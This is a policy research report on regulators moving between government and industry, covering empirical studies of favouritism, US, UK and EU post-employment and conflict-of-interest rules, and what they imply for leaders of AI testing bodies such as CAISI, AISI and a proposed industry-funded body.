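*chance of a grant = β × (this firm later hired this examiner) + examiner's usual rate + firm's usual rate + year effect*

The examiner's usual rate accounts for examiners who are generous to everyone, and the firm's usual rate accounts for firms that file good applications. The remaining difference, *β*, is an examiner's extra generosity towards a future employer, which was about 8.5 percentage points. On average, examiners granted 63% of applications, so an examiner who would normally approve 63 out of 100 would approve about 71 from the firm that later hired her. Across different versions of the test, the relative increase was between 12.6% and 17.6%.

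Examiners might still have favoured a firm because they honestly preferred its work. Several other results make this less likely:

- Revolvers were also lenient towards firms in the same ZIP code as the one that hired them, where they had presumably been willing to work.
- They were lenient towards firms near their old universities, although examiners who stayed at the patent office were not.
- The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
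- Patents that went to an examiner's future employer later received 21–27% fewer citations, which suggests that they were weaker inventions.

The office also assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so an examiner can't easily choose a favoured firm's good applications. The pattern is strong evidence of favouritism. But the examiners were junior staff who made many small decisions, and Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that the pattern could arise without an explicit deal.

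State insurance commissioners are a closer match for the head of an AI body because each leads an agency. Tenekedjieva (2021), in *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, traced the careers of 271 commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018. About 37% later worked in insurance, and 28% did so within a year of leaving office. InsuranceNewsNet, a trade publication, reported a higher share in *Switching Sides*, where 24 of the 50 commissioners in office in 2015 went directly into the industry.

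An insurance commissioner sends auditors to check whether an insurer can pay its claims. Every insurer should be examined at least once every five years, but the commissioner can order an exam sooner and decides what happens afterwards. Insurers have good reason to dislike exams because they pay for them, the exams last about eight months on average, and a bad result can force an insurer to correct its published accounts.

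Tenekedjieva compared commissioners within the same state, allowing for the number of insurers and for the department's budget and staff. The revolvers:

- carried out about 9% fewer exams a year
- were about 14% less likely to examine an insurer early
- were 7% less likely to make an insurer correct its accounts after an exam, and 10% less likely if the insurer was big enough to be a probable employer
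- suspended about 25% fewer insurers' licences to sell in the state.

Revolvers reacted less than non-revolvers when an insurer's capital fell. If they had needed fewer exams because they were experts who knew where to look, they should have reacted faster.

Insurance commissioners who later joined the industry carried out more exams shortly before they left office, but those exams were no more likely to end badly for the insurer. Tenekedjieva thinks the exams worked a bit like job interviews, introducing commissioners to insurers, who got an easy inspection. This is a guess about motives, but it fits the data.

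Her estimates of the damage are less certain. She found that life insurers overstated the value of their bonds more in states where revolvers had regulated insurance before the 2008 financial crisis, which inflated the industry's reported capital by up to 10%. That comparison uses only one figure per state, so some other difference between the states could explain the result. She also calculated that consumers may overpay by up to $27 billion a year. She based this on how much an insurer's sales fall after it corrects its accounts, but customers who would have avoided the insurer had they known more did not necessarily waste all the money they paid it.

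A more basic limit of the study is that nobody knows how strict a commissioner ought to be. Tenekedjieva acknowledges that the commissioners who stayed out of the industry might have been too strict. The bond figures suggest they were not, but those figures are the weaker part of her evidence.

Credit analysts show a narrower kind of favouritism. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left a rating agency to work for a company they had rated, using other agencies' ratings of the same companies as a benchmark. Analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before they moved, but there was no sign that they did so for the other companies they covered. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at a modest level, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary).

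### Where revolvers were strict

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, studied 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC won, whether the case led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

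In cases that included damages, lawyers who later left for law firms had won more than their colleagues. The other two measures showed no general difference. The results were clearest for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a middling firm, those who joined one in the top quarter for such work had won 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include a charge against the chief executive. Che's theory predicts this, since those firms would have the most use for a lawyer who is good at SEC cases.

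However, enforcement was weaker on some measures when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or joined firms that already employed many SEC alumni. Those firms may have hired them more for their contacts than for their courtroom skill.

The study also covers only cases the SEC brought. A lawyer who wants to help a future employer can do it best by never bringing the case, and the SEC doesn't publish a list of people it investigated and let go. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. The researchers tried to address this by looking at cases with heavy media coverage, which the SEC could hardly have dropped, and found nothing unusual. That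 helps, but it provides little evidence about cases with less coverage, where dropping a charge would be easiest.

The evidence on bank regulators is weaker. For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for US banking regulators. More officials left for banks when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should have left if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. They think this fits a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which officials learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge.

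But the CVs show only who moved and when. They don't link anyone's decisions to a later employer, so a regulator could have favoured one bank without affecting the totals. Another, more ordinary explanation is that banks in trouble with their regulator need people who understand it, and would hire them whether those people had been strict or lenient. Lucca and colleagues call their own test "admittedly naïve", which seems right.

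They cite more direct evidence on the link between strictness and departures. Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found that state bank regulators who had given harsher ratings to the banks they supervised were more likely to leave for the private sector.

Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found both strictness and favouritism among the same people. She followed 245 analysts at Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings, from 2000 to 2009, of bundles of loans that investment banks had put together and sold as securities. Of these analysts, 27% later joined a leading bank whose deals Moody's rated. A separate team at Moody's corrected the ratings later, so Kempf could count an analyst's mistakes without relying on the analyst's own judgement.

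An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than average (better than about five in six colleagues) was 78% more likely to get a job at one of these banks. Analysts also seem to have worked harder when they had a better chance of being hired. Kempf estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by 38–44%, based on changes in how much the banks were hiring and on the departures of colleagues who had started in the same year.

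Yet an analyst who had been optimistic about a particular bank's deals was more likely to get a job at that bank, while general optimism didn't help. So the job market rewarded analysts for being careful in most of their work but generous about a future employer's deals.

### Leaders and junior staff

Most of these studies cover people well below the top of an agency. deHaan and colleagues say their results don't extend to the SEC's leadership, the level that matters most for an AI body.

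The limited evidence on leaders mostly points towards leniency, though not uniformly. Besides Tenekedjieva's work, Grace and Phillips's earlier study of insurance commissioners, *Regulator performance, regulatory environment and outcomes* (2008), examined the price of car insurance. In states that regulated prices, insurance was slightly more expensive under commissioners who later joined the industry, but cost no more than in a competitive market under those who moved to another state government job. According to the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, the largest effect came from commissioners who later sought higher political office. Grace and Phillips suspected that these commissioners wanted the industry's support in future campaigns, a motive that a rule about later jobs would not address.

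Lucca and colleagues also cite a study by Cohen (1986) of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telecoms. Commissioners who later worked in the industry voted more in its favour during their final year.

On the other side, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, argue that senior US regulators build up "bureaucratic capital" by regulating and enforcing actively, which shows future employers that they are competent. This is a working paper about careers in many agencies. Active enforcement in general could also go along with leniency towards one firm, as it did at Moody's.

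### People who come from the industry

Much less of this research concerns people who move from a firm to its overseer, as Collin Burns briefly did at CAISI. deHaan and colleagues had data on the earlier careers of some of the lawyers they studied. Those who had come from private law firms got much the same results as the rest. But the sample was smaller, and working for a law firm that defends companies isn't the same as working for a company under investigation, because a former defence lawyer has no obvious reason to like a company she never worked for.

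In *Revolving Elites* (2019), Cox and Thomas called the research on SEC staff inconclusive and looked at the agency's leaders instead. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), they worry that heads of SEC divisions may bring cultural biases with them. Such biases are similar to the shared outlook that Kwak described, and just as hard to measure.

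Researchers who studied the EU's financial authorities are more optimistic. In King's College London's *Why revolving door in top financial sector jobs may not be quite so problematic*, they argued that people who had moved several times were likely to have broad industry experience that would help them in a top post. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't show how these people treated their former employers.

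### What do firms gain from hiring former officials?

A firm can benefit from hiring a former official even if she didn't favour it while in office. The evidence is mixed on whether the public benefits too.

According to Tenekedjieva's summary, Shive and Forster (2017) found that firms took less risk after hiring former US financial regulators, which suggests that the firms wanted expertise and used it. Tenekedjieva also reports that *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, by Emery and Faccio, found that firms that hired federal regulators paid fewer fines but committed more wrongdoing. A former regulator could teach a firm to behave better or to avoid punishment, and fewer fines alone wouldn't show which had happened.

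According to Tenekedjieva, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2012) and Bertrand and colleagues (2014) found that in lobbying, firms hire former congressional staff more for their contacts than for their knowledge. The commissioners she studied may have had a similar appeal. Of their later insurance jobs that she could classify, 54% involved dealing with government.

This weakens Che's argument that the prospect of an industry job makes officials stricter. A firm that wants to hire a former commissioner to call her old department has no reason to prefer one who made enemies there or in the industry.

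### Do restrictions change behaviour?

Tenekedjieva tested this using changes in state laws on what former officials could do. Between 2000 and 2017, 12 states made 14 such changes, and all but one tightened the rules. Most of the laws stopped people from lobbying, representing others before their old department or helping firms they had regulated. The laws covered state employees or department heads in general, so the states probably weren't reacting to the behaviour of a particular insurance commissioner.

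A law of this kind makes industry jobs harder to get or worth less, so it should make revolvers stricter if they are lenient because they hope for such a job. It should not affect how lenient they are if the reason is simply that lenient people like working in industry.

Revolvers became stricter after the laws changed. About a year later, they began carrying out more exams relative to other commissioners. They had been about 4% less likely than other commissioners to make a large insurer correct its accounts, and that gap disappeared after the change. The two groups had not been converging before the laws changed.

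This is the best evidence here that restrictions can work and that hope of a job was part of the cause. I put less weight on the exact size of the change, because a stricter law may affect which commissioners go into the industry as well as how they behave.

 

A new restriction can push officials to leave early if it applies only to those still in office when it takes effect. The Revolving Door Project describes a Florida commissioner who resigned days before the state's cooling-off period rose from two years to six.

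Restrictions can also deter people from public service, an effect these studies measure poorly. Tenekedjieva's commissioners were mostly in mid-career and had already committed themselves to government, so her data can't show how many younger people would stay away because of the rules. Tabakovic and Wollmann raise the same concern, and warn that their evidence of favouritism doesn't by itself justify a cooling-off period. Kempf's results suggest that a ban on all bank jobs would make analysts less careful. She thinks a narrower ban, covering only the banks whose deals an analyst has recently rated, would do less damage.

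### Why do the results differ?

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Lucca and colleagues looked at strictness in general, and most of the SEC results are also averages across cases. Cornaggia and colleagues looked at how people treated the company that later hired them. Someone can be strict on average and still lenient towards one firm, so the averages don't rule out favours to a future employer.

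The jobs also differ. The first three columns after the group's name in this table are judgements based on the studies' descriptions.

| Group | Freedom to be lenient | Likely employers | Would leniency show? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | High; supervisors rarely object | Law firms that file applications | Only years later, in citations | Lenient towards future and possible employers |
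| Insurance commissioners | High; they choose the timing and outcome of exams | Insurers | Mostly if an insurer fails | Lenient in general, more so towards large insurers |
| Moody's analysts | Fairly high | Investment banks | Yes; another team corrects ratings | More accurate, with some favours to one bank |
| SEC trial lawyers | Lower, once a case is public | Law firms | Partly, in court records | Tougher on average |
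| Bank regulators | Varies | Banks | Partly | More exits when enforcement is strict |

Differences in freedom and in the chance of exposure seem to explain the pattern fairly well. The two groups with the most freedom and the least chance of exposure were the most lenient. Trial lawyers worked on cases that were already public, and Moody's had a team that would find an analyst's mistakes. With only five groups, though, almost any explanation based on their jobs can be made to fit.

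The number of possible employers seems to matter less than whether an official can guess which one will hire her. Many law firms hire patent examiners, yet the examiners still favoured the firms they might work for. An official who can't guess may be lenient towards every plausible employer, which could include most of the industry.

Another explanation, from Tenekedjieva, is that states regulate insurance while the federal government regulates most of finance, and state regulators tend to be more lenient. But patent examiners are federal employees, so this can't be the whole explanation.

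More recent work supports the idea that the effects of changing sides depend on the job. Eckstein and colleagues collected the career histories of 6,430 directors and executives at S&P 500 companies and argued that the law should stop treating the revolving door as a single practice. Their data identify which agencies these people came from, but not how they behaved there.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

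The head of an AI testing body is more like an insurance commissioner than an SEC trial lawyer, because she has wide discretion and outsiders would often not notice if she were lenient. Her likely future employers are also easy to guess, and to avoid offending any of them she would have to be lenient towards nearly the whole industry.

Several of the former officials recruited by AI labs now deal with governments, as many former commissioners did. A head who expects that kind of job has little to gain from showing that she can find flaws in a model.

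Her technical staff may be more like Kempf's analysts, because labs would want them for their skill. The prospect of a lab job would do more to encourage careful testing if someone later checked their results, as at Moody's. When CAISI and AISI test the same model, one may find what the other missed, but neither is responsible for correcting the other's work.

Leniency is less valuable to AI labs than to insurers, at least for now. An insurance commissioner can suspend a firm's licence or put a failing insurer under state control, but CAISI can't stop a lab from releasing a model, so its director has less to offer. That would change if labs had to pass a test before they could sell a model.

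SAFA would be different again, because the firms under its standards would probably pay for it. The rating agencies may be the closest match, since they are private companies paid by those they rate. Kempf's and Cornaggia's results suggest that staff at such a body could do careful work in general and still favour a future employer, but they don't show how its head would behave.

Tenekedjieva's study would be hard to repeat for AI overseers. In her data, exams under a revolver were 2.4 percentage points less likely to force an insurer to correct its accounts, from a base of about 34%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 6,000 exams under each type of commissioner. AI testing bodies have had only a few heads, and none of them will judge thousands of frontier models. A director could therefore be as lenient as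 the average revolver in insurance, and researchers could not tell from her record.

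## What do conflict-of-interest and post-employment rules require?

Ethics rules mostly cover an official's shares, job negotiations and later contacts with the government, which are easier to check than leniency toward labs. In the United States, they limit what an official may decide in office and whom she may contact afterwards, but they rarely stop her from joining a lab. British and EU authorities have more say over which jobs former officials take. None of these rules would govern how the head of a private body such as SAFA treats the labs.

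### Shares and job talks

The main US rule is section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, and breaking it is a crime. A federal official may not take part "personally and substantially" in a matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. The law also treats the financial interests of these people and organisations as if they were hers:

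- her spouse, minor children and business partners
- any organisation where she is an officer, director, trustee or employee
- anyone with whom she is negotiating for a job or has already arranged one.

Offenders face up to a year in prison, or up to five years if they acted wilfully.

A CAISI director has to stand aside from any matter that would have a "direct and predictable effect" on her financial interests, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016). If she owned Google shares, she couldn't work on a test of a Google model, and she might also have to stay out of a test that could delay a close rival. A testing standard for all frontier labs would probably require her to stand aside too, because it would affect a small group of identifiable companies. The ethics office exempts diversified funds and small holdings of publicly traded shares, but not small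 holdings of shares in a privately held lab.

The law may already require some of Paul Christiano's recusals at CAISI. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which has a large stake in OpenAI. If he is a government employee, as his advisory post suggests, section 208 requires him to stay out of matters that would directly affect the foundation's finances. That largely covers his promise to avoid OpenAI matters. He has also promised to avoid all model evaluations, which may go further than the law requires.

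The rule on job talks applies once an official starts negotiating, and related regulations require her to stand aside even earlier, for instance when she sends a company her CV. This leaves a big gap, because an official who merely hopes that a lab will offer her a job next year has nothing to declare. The director in the earlier invented example would not break section 208 by approving the model if she waited until afterwards to discuss a job.

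An official can also ask for a waiver. She must fully disclose the interest, and the person responsible for appointing her must decide in writing, beforehand, that it is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect her work. Members of federal advisory committees can get a waiver more easily, if the government's need for their services outweighs the possible conflict. Agencies must release copies of both kinds of waiver on request, though they may remove some information. A 1989 law required agencies to send copies to the ethics office, which made them all available, but Congress dropped that requirement the following year.

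### Former employers

Under a federal regulation on impartiality (5 C.F.R. 2635.502), an official who left an employer within the past year shouldn't take part in a matter to which that employer is a party if a reasonable person would question her impartiality. Her agency can let her take part anyway if it decides that the government's need for her outweighs the concern.

A related rule covers special payments to departing employees. If a company learns that an employee may join the government and then decides to pay her more than $10,000 outside its normal pay scheme, she generally has to stay out of cases involving the company for two years. A lab that gave a departing researcher extra shares as a farewell gift could trigger this rule.

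Neither rule would have prevented Collin Burns from running CAISI. He would have had to recuse himself from cases involving Anthropic for a year after leaving the company, unless Commerce authorised him to take part. He could still have worked on general standards and tests of other labs' models, as long as he had no financial interest in the outcome. If Commerce dropped him because of his ties to Anthropic, it went further than the ethics rules required.

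A year is short, since loyalty to a former employer can last much longer. The regulation also doesn't cover a general standard that happens to suit that employer.

### The Sacks waivers

David Sacks's time as White House AI and crypto czar shows how much a waiver can allow. Weiss (2025) reported that Sacks and his investment firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which was his own. He also sold some technology holdings, including stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But he and the firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to The Public's Radio.

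On 5 March 2025, White House counsel David Warrington gave Sacks a waiver for "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", as quoted by The Lever. This let Sacks work on a rule for the whole crypto industry even if it affected his investments, but the wording doesn't cover a decision about one named company in which he had a stake. The White House also waived restrictions so that he could keep AI investments, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025).

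Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called these "sham ethics waivers" that lacked the rigorous, objective analysis they needed. According to a Senate Banking Committee letter, the public couldn't check the crypto waiver's factual claims because the government hadn't released Sacks's financial disclosure form. Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold "hundreds of millions of dollars" in promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money (Michigan Public, 2025).

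The legal test is whether the interests the White House adviser kept were too small to affect his work. Selling so much reduced his conflict of interest, but it doesn't establish that what he kept met that test. The White House also judged his conflicts itself, although it had reason to want him in the job, and outsiders had little they could use to check its conclusion.

A similar waiver would be harder to defend for the director of CAISI. While a policy adviser with hundreds of small investments may not know which of them a decision will help, a director who owned shares in one of a handful of labs would know whether a decision helped that lab.

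### The 130-day limit

Sacks was a *special government employee*, a category meant for temporary or part-time staff. Such employees may work up to 130 days in any 365, or about two and a half days a week. Warren's office pointed out that companies can pay them for time they spend on government work. Section 209 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for a company to pay an ordinary federal official for doing his government job, and for the official to accept the payment.

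In September 2025, eight members of Congress, led by Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury, began investigating whether Sacks had exceeded the limit. He left the post on 26 March 2026, saying he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, according to Reuters. That was more than a year after he started, and the Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026) noted that the length of time had raised questions.

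Sacks's long tenure doesn't prove that he broke the 130-day limit. Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that he did not serve the days consecutively, and an adviser who works two days a week could stay for years. But no public count of his days seems to exist, so outsiders can't check whether he stayed within the limit.

Sacks now co-chairs the president's science council, whose members include Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The council is a federal advisory committee, so the easier test for waivers could apply to Sacks and to other members who are special government employees. It is unclear which members, if any, have waivers.

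### Contacts after leaving office

Section 207 of the U.S. Code restricts former officials. It mostly forbids them to contact the government for someone else with the intention of influencing it. The main bans for people leaving the executive branch are:

| Length | Who it covers | What the former official may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Everyone, including part-time advisers | Contact any federal agency or court about a matter involving specific parties in which she took part personally and substantially |
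| Two years | Everyone, including part-time advisers | Do the same about such a matter if it was pending under her responsibility in her last year, even if she never worked on it |
| One year | Senior officials | Ask her former agency for official action on any matter |
| Two years | Very senior officials, such as cabinet secretaries and the highest-ranking White House aides | Ask her former department, or any top political appointee in the executive branch, for official action on any matter |

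The permanent ban covers matters that involve a "specific party or parties", such as an agreement with one lab, but usually not a general rule for all labs. If Chris Fall joined Anthropic, he could probably never represent it to the government in the export-control dispute he reportedly helped to handle, but he could help write its comments on a new industry-wide rule.

Whether an official counts as senior depends mainly on basic pay. The threshold was about $195,000 in 2025, so the salary an agency sets for its head can determine whether the one-year ban applies. A part-time adviser who worked fewer than 60 days in the last year of service is exempt from the ban.

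The ban can also cover only part of a department. In 2008 the Office of Government Ethics approved a Commerce Department request to treat NIST as a separate agency for this purpose, according to the Federal Register (2008). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, is also listed as separate in FindLaw's copy of the current list. A senior CAISI official who left for a lab could therefore ask that bureau for help on her first day there, as long as the permanent and two-year bans didn't cover the matter.

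Arvind Raman would face a wider ban if he left. As director of NIST, he is presumably on the government's top pay scale, and officials on that scale can't use the exception for separate agencies, so his ban would cover the whole Commerce Department.

The reported plan to move CAISI staff to the White House could change their restrictions too. The law treats an official on loan to another agency as an employee of both. For the one-year ban, it also treats the president's office and its councils as one agency. So a senior CAISI official on loan to the White House science office could not lobby NIST or any part of the president's office for a year after leaving both posts.

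### What section 207 leaves out

A former official who joins a lab may still help it behind the scenes, as the Department of the Interior explains in its guide for departing staff. She can advise the lab on what to argue and which official to ask, as long as she doesn't contact the official herself or have someone else pass on a message as hers.

Congress has written wider bans for some kinds of work. For a year after leaving government, officials who took part in certain trade or treaty negotiations may not use restricted information to advise anyone about those negotiations. For the same period, former senior officials may not advise a foreign government on how to influence American officials. No similar ban covers advising an AI lab, American or foreign.

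Section 207 doesn't stop former executive officials from lobbying Congress for an American company. It also has an exception for people who contact an agency only to provide scientific or technical information under a procedure the agency accepts. The exception makes sense for AI, because a lab's safety researchers need to tell testers how a model works. But a former CAISI director could get a better result for her employer by explaining why a test is flawed. The exception doesn't cover persuasion, but in a dispute over test results it would be hard to separate persuasion from technical facts.

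The president can waive section 207 only in a few cases, for people who return to a government-owned facility run by a contractor, such as Los Alamos National Laboratory, so he can't use the waiver to let someone lobby for OpenAI.

A few American officials, including some who awarded large contracts and some senior bank examiners, are barred from taking certain jobs after leaving government. Testing a lab's models does not alone appear to bar CAISI's director from taking a job at that lab.

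### Presidential pledges

Some presidents have required their appointees to pledge to follow stricter rules. Joe Biden's pledge extended the one-year contact ban for senior appointees to two years. It also barred them for one year from helping others lobby where they could not lobby themselves, which partly closed the gap that allowed behind-the-scenes work. New appointees had to stay out of matters involving a former employer for two years, twice as long as the impartiality rule requires.

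Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. He had issued his own pledge in 2017 and revoked it as he left office four years later. No new pledge seems to have replaced Biden's, so probably only the ordinary statutes and regulations now bind someone like Jay Clayton or CAISI's next director. Pledges are weak protection because a president can cancel one without Congress.

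### A CAISI director joins a lab

Suppose CAISI's director signs an agreement to test a lab's models. Months later, she starts talking to the lab about a job and recuses herself from matters involving it. She then resigns and joins the lab the next day. She worked full-time for CAISI and earned enough to count as senior, but was not on the top pay scale.

| What she wants to do for the lab | Day 1 | Month 13 | Month 25 |
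|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job, with salary and shares | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask a federal official to change the testing agreement she signed | No | No | No |
| Ask CAISI to revise a test that was pending under her in her last year but that she never worked on | No | No | Yes |
| Ask CAISI for a decision on an unrelated new matter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ask the export-control bureau for a licence that she had nothing to do with at CAISI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
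| Lobby Congress for weaker testing rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advise the lab's staff on how to deal with CAISI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give CAISI purely technical information through an approved procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries apply only if she keeps confidential information secret. She would still have to protect classified information, and non-disclosure agreements or trade-secret law could stop her from sharing what rival labs had told CAISI.

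The hardest case is a new model that the lab submits under the old agreement. If an ethics official treated the model's test as a new matter, the former official could ask CAISI about it in month 13. If the test counted as part of the agreement she signed, the permanent ban would apply. The answer would depend on how closely the facts and parties match and how much time has passed. She would be wise to get written advice from CAISI's ethics office before contacting CAISI about the test.

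Most of the restrictions have ended by month 25, but by then the lab may already have got most of what it wanted from her. From day 1, she could tell its staff which kinds of evidence persuade CAISI and which weaknesses CAISI's testers tend to miss, as long as she revealed nothing secret. This advice would be most useful in her first months, while it was still current.

Elizabeth Kelly's move from the US AI Safety Institute to Anthropic resembles this example, and Section 207 didn't prevent it. If she took a personal and substantial part in her institute's agreement with Anthropic, she can never represent the company to the government on that agreement. She left in February 2025, so any two-year ban would end in February 2027. There is no sign that she has broken any of these rules.

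### A White House adviser goes to SAFA

Suppose a senior White House adviser negotiates an agreement with one lab and later becomes SAFA's chief executive. If he starts discussing the job while still in government, he has to stay out of any matter from then on that would directly affect SAFA's finances, such as an order that gives it official work.

It is less clear whether he must also avoid matters that affect the labs. If SAFA already existed and negotiated with him, it would be the prospective employer. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated with him because SAFA didn't yet exist, there would be a good argument that the law covers each lab's interests too. A careful ethics lawyer would probably tell him to stand aside from matters affecting any of the three, which would rule out most of an AI adviser's work.

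After he leaves, the permanent ban prevents him from approaching the government on behalf of SAFA or a lab about the agreement he negotiated. For a year, he also can't ask anyone in the president's office for official action. If he was one of the highest-ranking aides, this second ban lasts two years and also covers cabinet secretaries and other top appointees across the executive branch.

This would be awkward if SAFA had hired him to get the government involved again, because he couldn't personally ask his old colleagues for at least a year. SAFA could send his deputy, and he could tell the deputy what to say. He could also lobby Congress himself. The one-year ban might not apply to a part-time adviser who had worked fewer than 60 days in his last year in government.

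These rules restrict his dealings with the government, and they don't apply to his decisions about the labs. As SAFA's chief executive he would no longer be a federal official, so sections 208 and 209 and the impartiality rule would not cover his new work. As far as federal ethics law is concerned, he could:

- own shares in a lab while setting its pass mark
- approve an auditor in which he had invested
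- negotiate for a job at Google while deciding how to respond to a failed Google test
- take his salary from the labs.

Each of these could be a crime if a CAISI director did the equivalent in her official work. SAFA's contract with him could forbid the first three, and laws on fraud and company officers' duties would still apply. But SAFA would have to write and enforce its own conflict rules, and so far it hasn't published any.

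### Britain after ACOBA

The British government's Business Appointment Rules require former ministers and senior civil servants to ask for advice before they take a job within two years of leaving office. The rules usually also ban them from lobbying the government during those two years. Cabinet ministers and the top civil servants in each department normally wait at least three months before starting work.

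When the government closed ACOBA in October 2025, it divided the committee's work. The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards now advises former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission advises on the most senior officials. Departments decide less senior cases themselves. AISI's director probably falls into this group, so the department that runs AISI would decide whether its own director could join a lab and on what terms.

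British restrictions can cover work that section 207 allows. Rishi Sunak's conditions, for instance, barred him from advising Anthropic, even in private, on bids related to the government's work. If the director in the first example had worked at AISI, her department could have told her to wait before joining the company, or to stay out of its work on AISI's tests.

Enforcement is weaker, since breaking the Business Appointment Rules is not in itself a crime. The government announced in 2025 that it would ask former ministers who seriously broke the rules to repay their severance pay. But severance is three months of a minister's official salary, which is probably small compared with what a lab could offer.

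### The European Union

Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations requires officials to tell their institution about any new job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job is related to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or set conditions. If the institution doesn't reply within 30 working days, the official may take the job.

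For 12 months after leaving, senior officials also may not lobby their former colleagues about matters they handled in those three years. The head of the European Commission's AI Office, who ranks as a director, would probably count as senior.

| | United States | Britain | EU institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the authorities stop or delay the job? | Rarely | They can advise or impose a wait, depending on the post | Yes, if it conflicts with the institution's interests |
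| Usual ban on lobbying former colleagues | One year for senior officials; longer for some matters | Two years | One year for senior officials, on matters they handled |
| Can restrictions cover private advice to the company? | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
| Main penalty | Prison or fines | Bad publicity; repayment of severance for ministers | Disciplinary action, which can reduce a pension |

For an AI overseer, the EU rules look strongest on paper because the Commission can assess the particular job. It could let a former AI Office director join a lab's research team but bar her from the lab's dealings with regulators. The rules' effectiveness depends on whether the Commission is willing to refuse people permission. In 2022 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, urged it to temporarily forbid more jobs when placing conditions on them would not be enough.

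### Independence under the AI Act

Article 70 of the EU's AI Act requires the national authorities that apply it to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" and to have enough money and enough staff who understand AI. It doesn't set a cooling-off period for the head of an authority or ban them from owning shares. Those restrictions depend on national law, so the head of Ireland's AI Office could face different ones from her counterpart in Spain.

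The Act is more specific about the panel of scientific experts who advise the AI Office and can warn it about dangerous models. Article 68 requires these experts to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests. Experts the Commission hires to evaluate a model must meet the same standard of independence.

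Someone who sat on the board of a lab's foundation would have trouble meeting that test, which CAISI doesn't apply to its advisers. The article is less specific about past ties and doesn't state how many years must pass before a former lab employee counts as independent.

### California's proposals for verifiers and auditors

Private auditors mostly fall outside the rules for public officials, although SAFA would depend on them. An early version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. The attorney general would have considered each applicant's independence from the AI industry, and could have withdrawn approval if a later change compromised it. This test would have applied to the organisation as a whole, leaving the attorney general to decide whether an individual verifier could own shares in a lab or go to work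 for one soon after certifying its model.

AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. Enrolment would make it easier to find out who had audited a lab, but wouldn't by itself prevent an auditor from taking a job there. It is unclear how far the latest version of either bill restricts shareholdings and later jobs, or whether either has become law.

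## How have industry-funded overseers chosen and constrained their leaders?

Three private American bodies resemble the one the labs are planning. FINRA oversees brokerage firms, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees auditors, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) evaluates nuclear power plants. Former officials have led all three. The leaders' authority depended less on their reputations than on whether firms could refuse to take part and whether a government agency would act if a firm ignored them. Relying on a leader's reputation could even do harm. The PCAOB's first chairman, who had run both the FBI and the CIA, resigned 18 days after his appointment, partly because officials had trusted his reputation instead of checking his record.

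### FINRA and the SEC

Brokerage firms fund FINRA, mainly through a yearly charge based on their revenue, a fee on trades and charges for registering staff. The law requires these firms to join, so they can't take their money elsewhere, which may make FINRA less likely to be lenient with them. FINRA (2009) reported that between 2004 and 2008 it and its predecessors expelled an average of 21 of nearly 5,000 firms and banned 433 people from the industry each year.

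The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules. It also hears appeals from firms and people that FINRA has punished, and it can remove FINRA's officers if they fail to enforce the rules.

FINRA's board picks the chief executive. Public members hold 12 seats, industry members hold 10 and the chief executive holds one, according to FINRA's announcement of four new governors. Governors serve three-year terms and can serve no more than two in a row. The public majority is weaker than it sounds because the board itself appoints the public governors from a nominating committee's list, and the chair can come from the industry. In July 2026 FINRA re-elected Scott Curtis as chair (Randall, 2026, *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*). Curtis is chief operating officer of Raymond James, which FINRA regulates.

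All three of FINRA's chief executives had worked at the SEC.

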